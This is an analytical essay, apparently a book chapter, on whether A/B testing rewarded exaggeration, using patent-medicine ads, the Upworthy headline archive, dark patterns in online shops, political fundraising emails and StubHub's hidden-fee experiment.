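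Many firms actively sought testimonials. An agent for Peruna, a best-selling tonic, offered a New Orleans man $5 to $10 for each endorsement he obtained, depending on how prominent the endorser was. Peruna also paid its endorsers 25 cents for every inquiry they answered favorably. At Liquozone, someone had struck out a passage in a doctor's letter saying that the product hadn't worked for him. Adams wrote to fifteen people whose letters a Buffalo firm had printed as evidence that its medicine cured consumption (tuberculosis). Seven of his letters came back undelivered, six brought no result, and two people confirmed that they had recovered. Adams found this suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than he thought, since people move and many don't answer strangers.

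This evidence shows that testimonials were common, but not whether they won tests. Hopkins, the only medicine advertiser whose test results appear above, published no testimonials in his years with a Wisconsin maker of cough and rheumatism cures. He said his offers there were almost irresistible without them.

When customers wrote in for advice, companies tried to sell to them again. The advertisements promised personal guidance from a doctor, or from Lydia Pinkham, whose name was on a popular remedy for women. In most cases, a typist earning $10 a week picked one of several form letters to send back. Pinkham had been dead for nearly twenty years, but her son's widow was also a Mrs. Pinkham, so the invitation to "write to Mrs. Pinkham" was literally true.

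The Quack Doctor's *A miraculous change right away quick* reproduces parts of a 1915 follow-up letter that an Ohio family had kept in a shoebox. The recipient, a Mr. Greene, had sent for a trial pair of Magic Foot Drafts, plasters that were supposed to draw rheumatism out through the soles of the feet, and had not ordered more. The company wrote that it was disappointed not to have heard from him that morning. It said stubborn cases might need up to six applications, which turned a failed trial into a reason to buy again. It also enclosed some fifty testimonials and asked whether he meant to go on suffering for the rest of his life. The letter is good evidence that a company used this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show whether the company had ever tried a gentler version.

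The names of people who answered such advertisements were also worth money. A Chicago broker offered Adams the use of 50,000 order forms from one medicine firm's customers, at $2 per thousand for thirty days, although the firm had promised to keep all correspondence confidential. This trade in names could change which messages won. Suppose that one household in ten is easily persuaded and answers bold promises 5 percent of the time, while the rest answer them 0.5 percent of the time. Every household answers a plain letter 2 percent of the time. Among the general public, the plain letter wins by 2 percent to 0.95. But easily persuaded households make up 53 percent of the people who answer a bold advertisement, so on a list of those people the bold letter wins by 2.9 percent to 2. A seller who tests only on past respondents may therefore conclude that exaggeration works, even though most people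 would have thrown the letter away.

### What a photograph was worth to a lender

Neither Hopkins nor Adams offers a large experiment with full results. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth*, supply one, carried out with a South African lender that made small, expensive loans to the working poor. The lender mailed offers to 53,194 former clients, all of whom had borrowed from it in the past two years but not in the past six months. It randomly varied the interest rate, the deadline for applying, and eight features of the letter:

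- whether there was a photograph, and of whom
- whether the letter showed one example loan or four
- whether the examples stated the interest rate as well as the monthly payments
- whether the letter suggested a use for the money, such as school fees
- whether it compared the rate with competitors' rates
- whether it mentioned a raffle for a cell phone
- whether it called the rate "special" or "low"
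- whether it mentioned that staff spoke the local language

Because the lender varied price and content independently, the researchers could calculate what interest-rate cut would have had the same effect as a photograph. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point raised the share of clients who took a loan by 0.3 percentage points. A photograph of a woman, one example loan instead of four, and no suggested use for the money each had roughly the effect of a two-point cut, or about six more borrowers per thousand letters.

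Most clients normally paid 11.75 percent a month, charged on the original sum for the whole term. On a typical loan of 1,000 rand (about $150) over four months, the interest came to 470 rand. Cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points would have reduced it to 390 rand. So the photograph increased demand by about as much as a saving of 80 rand, on a loan equal to about a third of the borrower's monthly income. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials of social policy, emphasizes in its summary that these were experienced customers in a competitive market.

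None of the three successful features makes any claim about the loan. The nearest thing to puffery in the letters was the description of the rate as "special" or "low", and the researchers did not single it out as effective. The success of the single example also goes against a mail-order motto that Hopkins endorsed, "The more you tell the more you sell." Both may be right, because Hopkins's readers were strangers to the seller, while these clients had borrowed before. The drafts in the previous section's example differed only in information and exaggeration. Real drafts also differ in other features, and testing can favor those without making the advertisement more or less honest.

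Bertrand and colleagues also sorted the features by whether they invited a quick, intuitive reaction or careful thought. Only the intuitive features had a statistically significant effect as a group. The researchers called this suggestive, since others might sort the features differently, and one of the three winners, leaving out a suggested use, came from the group meant to prompt thought. They had chosen most of the features from earlier laboratory research and reported only modest success in predicting which would matter. An advertiser who borrows a tactic that won elsewhere therefore takes a considerable risk. The winner's curse has probably also inflated the estimates for the three winners.

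The result for deadlines casts doubt on common trade advice. Hopkins told letter writers to set an expiry date because readers tend to delay, and he pointed out how many successful letters had one. In the South African experiment, demand rose sharply as the deadline lengthened from two weeks to six, and shorter deadlines did not make people apply sooner. The experiment compared short deadlines with long ones, whereas Hopkins was recommending a deadline over none at all. But his evidence was weak, because unsuccessful letters may have had expiry dates just as often.

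The researchers found no significant link between a letter's content and later default. That was good news for the lender, but it is weaker evidence about whether the more persuasive letters brought in people who should not have borrowed. The typical loan carried an annual rate of about 200 percent, so a client who repaid it in full might still have been better off without it.

### Did testing make advertising more extravagant?

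Extravagant advertising is much older than systematic testing, so sellers evidently learned without split runs that sick people respond to large promises. Wood's *The Story of Advertising* (1958) includes patent-medicine advertisements in its account of the trade's early days in England. Adams traced one trick back to at least the early 1860s, in which a supposed sufferer, miraculously cured, offers to send the prescription free to anyone who writes. The prescription Adams examined used invented ingredient names, so no druggist could fill it and the patient had to buy the medicine from the advertiser.

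Testing therefore can't have been the origin of exaggeration, but it may have increased it. Early advertisers also had some feedback, because printing an address and waiting for the mail gave them a rough idea of which advertisements were profitable. Adams quoted an advertising firm's estimate that advertising accounted for over 90 percent of the earning capacity of the leading patent medicines. A maker whose advertisements didn't attract customers was likely to go out of business, and its wording would disappear with it. This slower selection could have favored bold promises for decades before anyone compared two headlines.

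To estimate the effect of testing, a historian could compare firms that began keying their advertisements with similar firms that never did. People who didn't know which advertisements had been keyed would check the claims against what chemists and doctors now know about the products. Suppose the share of advertisements with a false promise rose from 40 to 60 percent among firms that took up testing, and from 40 to 55 percent among the others. Testing might then be responsible for about 5 of the 20 points. That estimate would be too high if the firms that adopted testing were already becoming bolder for some other reason.

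Hopkins made a crude comparison of this kind in 1923. The keyed advertisements he saw were crowded, wordy and full of specific details, while the unkeyed ones relied on slogans, entertainment and repetition of a name. If he was right, testing made advertising less boastful. But he was promoting keyed advertising, and he sometimes inferred from an advertisement's appearance that its owner had tested it.

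Patent medicines don't fit his pattern. Their makers depended on measurable sales as much as any mail-order firm, yet they kept promising to cure consumption. This may be because buyers found it harder to judge a medicine for themselves than a product like an incubator, whose chicks a farmer could count. A patient who took Dr. King's New Discovery for Consumption, a mixture of morphine and chloroform, coughed less and felt more cheerful while the disease got worse.

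## What did headline tests and click-optimized advertisements reward?

Hopkins published none of the figures behind his two thousand headlines. The news site Upworthy, founded in 2012 to bring large audiences to "stuff that matters", later let researchers release nearly all of its own test data. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 A/B tests that the company ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests produced 538 million impressions (showings of a headline to a visitor) and 8.2 million clicks. By the end of 2013, people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, and other publishers were imitating its headlines.

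### One test, step by step

Upworthy commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story. They picked the four or five they thought most promising, sometimes pairing them with different images, and the website showed each visitor one at random. The site ran only one test at a time. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces the results for a story about gas fracking in New York.

| Headline | Click-through rate | Clicks | Impressions |
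|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 0.56% | 15 | 2,675 |
| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 0.72% | 19 | 2,639 |
| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And … | 1.24% | 34 | 2,734 |

The third headline, which ended with "Catastrophic Gas Fracking", drew 73 percent more clicks per view than the second. If all three had been equally likely to be clicked, chance would produce differences this large about one time in sixty.

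An editor followed these counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when satisfied, with no planned sample size. The dashboard also showed a figure labeled "significance", which compared a headline's clicks with those of earlier headlines on the same pages, using a formula that engineers kept changing. It wasn't a measure of statistical significance. After stopping a test, the editor could publish the leading version, choose another, or write new ones and test again. Tests took up about 23 percent of the site's traffic, close to the share that Yahoo's test hour used.

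A single test of whole headlines can't show which feature brought in the clicks. The winning headline here almost certainly wasn't literally true, but it also mentioned a celebrity and used an alarming adjective. The headline that came last made an extreme claim too, that this was New York's "Last Chance". Researchers have therefore looked for features that recur among winners across thousands of tests.

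### Negative words, simple words and numbers

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word was associated with a 2.3 percent higher click-through rate, and each positive word with a 1.0 percent lower one. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39 percent, so one more negative word would mean roughly three more clicks from every 10,000 viewers.

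The effect of negative words varied by emotion. Words of sadness raised clicks slightly, words of fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers had predicted gains for all three. They suggest that anger and fear may encourage sharing, which is public, more than clicking, which is private. That would matter for Upworthy because its stories spread largely through Facebook, but its tests counted clicks on its own site.

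Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. The dictionary counted "Kind" as positive in a headline that called a question "Kind of Important". The main result held up with two other dictionaries. A harder problem is that Upworthy randomized which headline a visitor saw, but its writers chose the words. If they tended to put negative words in more vivid headlines, the vividness would explain some of the effect, just as a free sample could explain the effect attributed to "overnight" in the liniment example.

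Even so, this is much better evidence than a collection of famous winners, because each comparison is between headlines for the same story. Negative words tended to do better in the tests, but this doesn't show that testing led Upworthy to publish a lot of them. Positive words were still slightly more common in the tested headlines, at 2.8 percent of all words against 2.6 percent for negative words. A researcher could check whether writers responded to the results by tracking the share of negative words in new drafts from month to month.

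Simpler headlines also drew more clicks, both at Upworthy and in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post*. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) measured simplicity by features such as common words and short sentences. The relationship was very weak, with differences in simplicity accounting for about 0.3 percent of the variation in click differences at the *Post* and 0.05 percent at Upworthy. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to the simple headlines, but professional writers did not. This is a good reason to test headlines, since the people who write them may misjudge how readers will respond.

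Longer headlines won more clicks at Upworthy, and length made no clear difference at the *Post*, so a simple headline did not have to be short. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites an analysis of the archive in which headlines containing numerals drew 5.2 percent more clicks, over twice the gain from a negative word. Hopkins would have expected this, although a numeral can just as easily introduce a list of "9 things" as a useful fact.

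### Leaving something out

Upworthy was best known for the "curiosity gap", a headline that leaves out something the reader will want to know. In an early success, its founders took a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and gave it a new title, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This Is What They Got". The renamed video drew 17 million views. This was not a randomized test, and earlier experiments on such headlines had given conflicting results.

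Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, proposed an explanation. A reader who has been told too little may not care, while one who has been told nearly everything has no reason to click. They scored headlines for concreteness by averaging ratings of the individual words. "Tomato" scores 5, "idea" scores 1.62, and the name of any person, place or organization gets the full 5. Across 8,977 tests, the effect of making a headline more concrete depended on m, the average concreteness of the headlines in its test:

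effect on the log-odds of a click = 0.168 − 0.058m

The effect is positive when m is below about 2.9 and negative above it. More concrete headlines did significantly better in the vaguest 8.7 percent of tests and significantly worse in 50.9 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. So curiosity gaps could backfire, but Upworthy's headlines much more often gave too much away.

The differences were moderate even at the extremes. In the vaguest test, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91 percent for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a fairly vague one. In the most concrete test, it predicts 1.17 percent for the vaguer headline and 1.06 percent for the more concrete one. These results come from people already on Upworthy's site, who may have liked teasing headlines more than most readers do.

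Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of what a headline withholds. "Two Lesbians Had a Baby" is easy to picture, but the rest of the caption still conceals the point of the video. Jung and An quote a pair of headlines that shows this withholding more clearly. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20 percent, compared with 0.27 percent for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" The winner names neither the superhero nor the illness. The loser also ends in a question, and Jung and An found that in tests from October 2014 onwards, headlines with question marks tended to lose to headlines without them. Asking a question is a standard way to arouse curiosity, so not every teasing device worked.

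### A fault in the randomization

In 2023 a researcher noticed that in some tests the headlines had received unequal numbers of views. Random assignment should give each headline nearly the same number, as it did in the fracking test, where the counts ranged from 2,639 to 2,734. Larger imbalances suggest that the assignment was not random.

Matias (2024) describes the likely cause. To cope with heavy traffic, Upworthy used a cache, an outside service that stores copies of web pages and delivers them to visitors. The website was still choosing headlines at random, but the cache apparently gave everyone the same version of a page until that copy expired, then fetched another. Visitors in one period might therefore have seen one headline, and visitors in the next period its rival. If a popular story about a celebrity brought in a different crowd in between, any resulting change in clicks would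 look like an effect of the second headline. Mail-order advertisers had the same problem when they ran one advertisement in January and another in March.

The fault probably lasted from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, and may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) gives these estimates and advises researchers to exclude those months from any study of cause and effect. Matias and colleagues could not inspect the cache's old settings, so they based their explanation on the timing of the imbalances and on interviews with former engineers.

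The seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive all repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their conclusions changed materially. Robertson and colleagues' results for positive and negative words barely changed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found gains for negative words, greater length, and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they". Those results barely changed either. Shulman and colleagues published a month before the formal correction and used Upworthy tests from the whole period. Their Upworthy result is so small that it needs the same check, though their *Washington Post* result doesn't depend on it.

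The averages are probably still reliable because there is no reason to expect the fault to favor one kind of wording. The cache would have helped a sad headline in one test and a cheerful one in the next. Single results from those months are much less trustworthy. The company was choosing some of its winners partly by the time of day during this period, which included November 2013, when Upworthy was at the height of its influence and had about 80 million visitors.

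### Did readers get used to the style?

Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click were about 27 percent lower for stories published one standard deviation later in the archive. They suggest that Upworthy's methods worked best while they were new to readers, but changes in the audience, the page design and the choice of stories could also explain the decline. If all headlines lost clicks at the same rate, the teasing ones would have kept their advantage over the plain ones.

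Two reanalyses from 2026, both of which leave out the flawed months, address the question more directly. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) sorted headlines into 50 groups with similar meanings and followed two comparisons between groups through 2014. In one comparison, the group that did better changed several times during the year. The click-through rate of a typical group moved by about 15 percent from one month to the next, so a rule drawn from February's tests could have been wrong by April. Still, if readers had been tiring of a style, its advantage should have shrunk steadily instead of coming and going.

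Jung and An found more stability. They trained a language model on clicks from tests before October 2014, then used it to predict the winners of later tests. It was right for 87 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They used only pairs whose click-through rates clearly differed, which makes the task easier. Even so, most of what won clicks in 2013 and early 2014 must still have been winning them in the following months. Correctly predicting the winners doesn't show whether their margins had narrowed.

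Staff at other platforms report that the size of an effect often shifts after the first few days of a test, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). They disagreed about how often this would change a decision, but sometimes it would. Three weeks after YouTube began ranking tabloid-style videos lower, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but after three months they were watching more than before the change. A three-week test would have favored keeping those videos prominent.

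### Clickbait can be true

Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues point out in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2021) that *clickbait* can mean either whatever attracts the most clicks or a recognizable style, with two-sentence headlines, emotional language and phrases like "what happened next". A sober newspaper headline could be clickbait in only the first sense. The style may put some readers off. One browser extension, Downworthy, replaced words like "awesome" on the pages its users visited.

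The archive is poor evidence on whether Upworthy's style beats ordinary headlines. The editors had no control group and tested the versions they thought would be most effective, so most tests compared one Upworthy-style headline with another.

Upworthy's editors acted on test results, but a rival could copy the style of its most popular stories without running any tests. Selection then works on the whole style, including any features that were there by accident. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized to the industry, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

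A headline's accuracy doesn't depend on its tone or on whether it withholds a detail. A negative headline about a disaster may be true, a cheerful one can be false, and one that conceals the superhero's name can still be accurate. The archive records each version's wording, views and clicks, but not whether the headline matched the article. To learn whether false headlines won more often, researchers would have to read a large sample of the articles, judge every tested headline against them without knowing which had won, and then compare accurate and inaccurate headlines for the same story.

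Upworthy met some of the conditions under which testing should inflate claims. Readers clicked before they had seen the article, and a disappointed reader lost only a minute or so and had little reason to complain. The findings on negative words and withheld information fit that account, but they concern tone and completeness, so they don't show how much the tests rewarded outright exaggeration.

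### Advertisements for a different game

Advertisements for mobile games are a clearer example of misleading messages. In September 2020 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against two Facebook advertisements for the games *Homescapes* and *Gardenscapes*. The advertisements showed puzzles in which the player pulls out pins in the right order, but players of the games spend most of their time lining up matching tiles. The developer, Playrix, replied that the games did include puzzles like those in the advertisements. The ASA considered the advertised puzzles too different from the main gameplay, and a disclaimer that not all the images showed actual gameplay did not change its decision.

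Game companies often judge advertisements by cost per install, the amount spent on advertising divided by the number of people who download the game. This measure could favor a misleading advertisement. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on an accurate advertisement and $1,000 on a misleading one that shows a pin puzzle. If the accurate one brings in 200 players and the pin puzzle brings in 500, the cost per install is $5 for the first and $2 for the second.

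The outcome may change if the company waits to see what the players spend. If those who came for the real game spend $6 each on average and those who came for the pins spend $1.50, the accurate advertisement makes $200 after costs and the misleading one loses $250. But if those who came for the pins spend $3 each, the misleading advertisement makes $500. The company would then still choose it after measuring spending, even though its players spent half as much on average and most of them might have deleted the game within minutes.

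This arithmetic shows only that testing could have selected such advertisements. The ASA was deciding whether players had been misled, so it did not need to establish how Playrix chose its advertisements. Playrix might have tested dozens of versions, or copied an idea that seemed to be working for a competitor. The company's own record of what each version cost per install, together with evidence of what its staff did after seeing the figures, would settle the question.

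### How many winners were just lucky?

A typical Upworthy headline got about 3,100 views and 42 clicks. Chance alone moves a count of that size by six or seven clicks in either direction, or about 15 percent. If four headlines were equally good, the one with the most clicks would still appear about 16 percent better than average.

The measured effects are far smaller. One extra negative word accounts for about one click in 42. If two headlines were otherwise identical, the one with the extra word would win only about 54 percent of the time, and an editor would need about two million views of each to detect the difference reliably. No one at Upworthy could have learned from a few tests that negative words help. Over thousands of tests, though, that small advantage could still make such words more common among the winning headlines without anyone noticing.

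Jung and An's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a test found a difference between equally good headlines by chance. In 67 percent of 4,305 later tests, at least one pair of headlines differed significantly at the usual 5 percent threshold. Four equally good headlines, which make six pairs, would produce such a pair about 20 percent of the time. If the headlines were equally good in every test without a significant pair, then for every four of those tests, about one more test of equally good headlines would have shown a significant difference by chance. These chance results would make up about 8 percent of all tests, or one in eight of those with a significant pair.

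That would be an upper limit if the editors had fixed each test's length in advance, because some tests without a significant pair must have involved real but small differences. But the editors watched the counts and stopped when they liked. Someone who compares two equally good headlines at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant difference, will find one about 19 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent expected from a single comparison. If habits like this doubled the false-alarm rate for a four-headline test to 40 percent, up to a third of the apparently clear results could be due to chance.

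Even when the headlines in a test really do differ, the winner may not be the best one. In the fracking test, the Yoko Ono headline's lead over the last-placed headline would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but its lead over the runner-up would arise about one time in twenty. An editor who concluded from this test that celebrities win clicks might have drawn a rule from luck, like the copywriter who adopted "overnight".

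## How did false urgency and hidden conditions become common in online selling and fundraising?

A false deadline is easier to catch than an inaccurate Upworthy headline, which people can check only by reading the article. Anyone who returns after the deadline can see whether the offer is still there. A team based mainly at Princeton University used a computer to make such return visits to online shops.

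The London designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark patterns* in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for any design that benefits an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving its users. Its count of dark patterns includes notices that only three shirts are left, even when that is true.

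### Checking the clocks

Software picked out 19,455 English-language shops from a list of 361,102 popular websites. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, then acted like a customer by opening a product page, choosing a size or color, adding the product to the cart and going to the checkout without paying. It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shops and saved about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, had software sort the remaining 1.3 million pieces into about 10,000 groups of similar wording, and searched the groups for signs of pressure or trickery.

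"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or about 11 percent of those it examined. The real share was probably higher, because the method relied on text and missed most tricks that depend on color or layout. The crawler also missed some checkout pages. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout for only 66.

The crawler revisited pages every four hours for five days to check messages that change over time. The researchers joined its screenshots of each countdown clock into a video and watched what happened when the clock reached zero. They also examined how pages produced the numbers in stock figures and in messages about other shoppers.

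| Message | Number found | Number false | What gave the false ones away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown clock | 393 | 157 | The clock restarted with the same offer, or ran out and the offer continued |
| Low-stock notice | 632 | 17 | The stock figure fell on a fixed schedule, or changed at random when the page loaded |
| Message about other shoppers | 313 | 29 | The page invented names or numbers, or presented old purchases as new |

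Two in five clocks were false, compared with fewer than one in thirty stock notices. Part of that difference arose because the researchers excluded stock figures that stayed the same between visits, reasoning that these were unlikely to be deceptive. A shop that permanently displayed "Only 3 left" would therefore not have been counted. The 17 stock notices counted as false also leave out those of a shoe shop that told customers to hurry because quantities were limited on nearly everything it sold.

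### Urgency from a plug-in

The crawler recorded what shops displayed, not what they earned, so these counts don't show that false clocks increased sales. More popular shops were more likely to have dark patterns, possibly because they had enough traffic to discover the tactics by testing. But they can also afford more marketing software, and some may have become popular partly by using such tactics.

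The researchers found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with notices about other shoppers. Code from these companies was present on 1,066 of the shops. More than half of the companies also offered urgency or scarcity messages. Two openly advertised that they could fake orders, and one of them titled its page about this "Fake it till you make it". Eight of the 17 shops with false stock figures were running code that someone else had written.

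A shopkeeper could therefore add a false notice by installing a plug-in, without running a test. Shops might still select among plug-ins by dropping those that don't seem to increase sales and recommending those that do. But a shop that installs a countdown clock just before Christmas will see sales rise whether or not the clock works. A/B tests would show whether the clocks themselves increase sales.

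### Emails that look like replies

Political fundraisers also use deadlines, and some make mass emails look like private correspondence. Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 emails from the 2020 US election cycle for *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2020). Most of the emails used at least one of six manipulative tactics to get people to open them. The 2023 journal version covers over 300,000 emails from more than 3,000 campaigns and organizations, and it classes three of the six tactics as actively deceptive.

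Manipulative tactics in campaign emails range from sensational subject lines, similar to Upworthy's headlines, to "From:" lines that make a message look like part of an ongoing conversation. Blue State, a fundraising agency, mentions deadlines and subject lines that begin with "re:" or "fwd:". According to its summary of the research, a vast majority of campaigns used manipulative tactics at least occasionally.

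A fake reply resembles the false claim about a suit's color. The recipient usually sees through it within seconds, but a sender who counts opened emails has already recorded a success. The fake reply might do worse if the sender counts donations instead, because some of the people it tricked will be annoyed. The fact that these subject lines are common doesn't show which measure senders used, or whether they tested the lines at all.

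### What the Obama campaign learned

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign left a better record of its testing, which measured donations. According to MarketingSherpa (2013), the staff tested messages on random groups of supporters and picked the best, then tested three subject lines and sent the winning combination to everyone else. They repeated this nearly every day for months. Bloomberg Businessweek (2012) reported that email brought in most of the $690 million the campaign raised online.

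On June 26, 2012, the Obama campaign tested a dozen subject lines for a single appeal, according to The Daily Dot. From small batches of emails, it estimated that "I will be outspent" would raise $2,540,866 and "The one thing the polls got right…" only $403,603. Bloomberg Businessweek counts 18 variants, perhaps because it included different messages as well as subject lines. The campaign sent the winner to tens of millions of people. That email raised $2.6 million, according to Harvard Gazette.

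The mailing raised slightly more than estimated, though the winner's curse should have made it raise less. Luck therefore probably played little part in this result, but one mailing is weak evidence. Wide gaps between versions seem to have been usual in these tests. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the worst versions raised 15 or 20 percent as much as the best.

As at Upworthy, withholding information didn't always improve results. The line that came last was an Upworthy-style teaser. The winning line plainly gave supporters a reason to donate and contained no deadline.

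The most successful subject line of the whole campaign was "Hey". The email director told Bloomberg Businessweek that the best lines looked like something another person might send. Plain text links could beat attractive buttons, ugly yellow highlighting helped, and mild swearing worked for a while. Each of these effects faded, so the staff had to keep testing. They bet on the results and were bad at predicting them.

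None of these features is false, although "Hey" sounds like a message from a friend. A fundraiser who learns that friendly subject lines bring in money has a reason to try a fake "re:" next. Campaigns could plausibly have gone from the tests of 2012 to the emails of 2020 this way, but only if someone was willing to write the fake reply. Showing that they did would require their own test results for the same email with and without the prefix.

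### A box that donors had to untick

SBS's *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation, describes how Trump's 2020 campaign used pre-ticked boxes to add further donations to the one a supporter had chosen to make. Around March 2020, the campaign added a yellow box to its donation page, already ticked, that made each gift repeat monthly. In June it tried a second pre-ticked box, known internally as a "money bomb", which added another donation. In September it changed the monthly withdrawals to weekly ones. By October, donors sometimes had to read nine lines of bold text before they reached the disclosure.

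One of those donors was a 63-year-old man in hospice care who lived on less than $1,000 a month. He gave $500, and within 30 days the campaign had withdrawn $3,000.

The campaign tried the money bomb in the days before Trump's birthday, June 14, which became its biggest day yet for online donations. It then kept both boxes for the rest of the race, which suggests that the result influenced the decision. The result was a poor measure of the money bomb's effect, because supporters might have given generously on the candidate's birthday anyway, and the investigation describes no comparison group.

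Trump's refunds rose soon afterwards. Until then, the Trump and Biden operations had each refunded about 2.2 percent of their online donations. From the day after the birthday until the end of the year, Trump's rate averaged 12.3 percent, while Biden's stayed about the same. WinRed, the company that processed the donations to Trump, said it emailed every donor in advance about repeat payments and made refunds easy to get. A Trump spokesman pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of transactions led to a formal dispute with a card company.

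In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) estimated how the weekly box affected giving. They studied 16 Republican campaigns, eight that added the box at various dates and eight that never did. For each campaign that added it, they measured the change in giving and subtracted the change at campaigns without it. This removes changes common to all the campaigns, such as the rush of donations before an election.

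The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8 percent in the week before the change to 10.1 percent in the week after. The researchers attribute $43.5 million in donations to the box, or about 11 percent of everything the eight campaigns received after adding it. Donors didn't compensate by giving less in other ways. The box also led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds, all on weekly donations, which suggests that some people had signed up by accident. In a pilot experiment, about half the people who encountered a similar ticked box didn't notice that it had made them buy something.

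Subtracting the refunds leaves about $40.6 million, so a campaign that waited for all the refunds before judging the box would still have kept it. Refunds are also an incomplete measure of regret, because they leave out donors who never noticed the withdrawals or who noticed but didn't ask for their money back.

But the weekly box can't explain most of Trump's refunds. His operation returned $64.3 million in the last two and a half months of 2020 alone, and its refund rate began rising in June, before the weekly box existed. The money bomb probably contributed, as did ordinary causes such as gifts above the legal limit.

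WinRed, the platform Trump's campaign used, said it was adopting the ticked box from ActBlue, the platform for Democratic donations, which had introduced it years earlier. ActBlue had begun to phase it out by 2021, except where a group was explicitly asking for repeat donations, but both Democratic congressional committees were still using it. After the 2020 election, two Republican senators in Georgia adopted the weekly version, and ticked boxes for repeat or extra donations appeared on the websites of the party's leaders in Congress. These politicians used the same platform as Trump and could see how much he had raised, so they didn't need to run their own test.

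### Fees that appear at checkout

A careful donor can find a ticked box on the page, but sellers can also leave a cost off the page until the buyer is about to pay. Mathur and colleagues' crawler found only five cases of this, but it often failed to reach the checkout, and software that groups similar phrases is poorly suited to detecting missing information.

Much better evidence comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. It charged buyers a fee of about 15 percent, and from January 2014 it included this fee in every price it displayed. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analyze an experiment that StubHub ran from August 19 to 31, 2015. For a random half of US visitors, the site left the fee out until checkout. These visitors would see a ticket at $100 and learn at checkout that it cost $115, while the others would see $115 from the start.

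The $100 price was a *selective claim*. The seller was asking that amount, but nobody could buy the ticket for it. However, every customer saw the full price before having to pay, and many left without buying.

| Measure | Late fee compared with upfront fee | Version that a test on this measure would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who clicked on a ticket | 19% more | Late fee |
| Purchases among those who reached the final page | 45% fewer | Upfront fee |
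| Visitors who bought at least once | 14% more | Late fee |
| Average spending per buyer | 5% more | Late fee |
| Revenue per visitor | 21% more | Late fee |
| Buyers who did not come back within a year | 3% fewer | Late fee |

People who saw the fee late were much more likely to abandon the purchase at the last step, but so many more of them reached that step that the site still made more sales. StubHub kept its sales figures confidential, so suppose that 100 of every 1,000 visitors buy when the fee is upfront and spend $200 each, for a total of $20,000. With the late fee, 114 buy and spend $211 each, for a total of about $24,050. An analyst who compared those totals would choose the late fee, whether or not the buyers were glad to have spent the extra money.

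The higher spending per buyer came from people choosing better seats, especially in the first four rows, so some of the extra money bought something of value. A fee of 15 percent adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding it makes the expensive seats look more affordable. But fewer than a quarter of the visitors who saw the late fee went back to look at other tickets. Those who did tended to look at cheaper ones, which suggests their first choice had been too expensive for them.

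The comparison may also have been unfair, because buyers in both groups drew on the same stock of tickets. If the late fee merely made people buy sooner, they could have left fewer good seats for everyone else. In a 2012 experiment that avoided this problem, StubHub showed upfront fees for 33 of 99 soccer matches and late fees for the rest, so everyone looking at a given match saw the same kind of price. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets to the matches with upfront fees. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in thirteen, so this evidence is weaker than the later result but consistent with it.

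Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment in which a German cinema concealed the surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, leaving sales unchanged.

On September 1, 2015, the day after its experiment ended, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across the entire site. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to showing that a test made a tactic standard, at least at one company. However, StubHub had also shown fees late before 2014, and it then used upfront prices for about 20 months even though the 2012 experiment had suggested that they would reduce sales.

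StubHub's experiment was poorly suited to testing Nelson's argument that sellers who disappoint their customers will lose them, although the last row of the table appears to contradict it. The two groups saw prices presented differently for less than two weeks in August. After that, the whole site changed, and the visitors who had seen upfront prices were also shown the fee late. Comparing the groups' behavior over the following year therefore couldn't show how a year of fees revealed late affected customers' trust.

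### How many people sign up by mistake?

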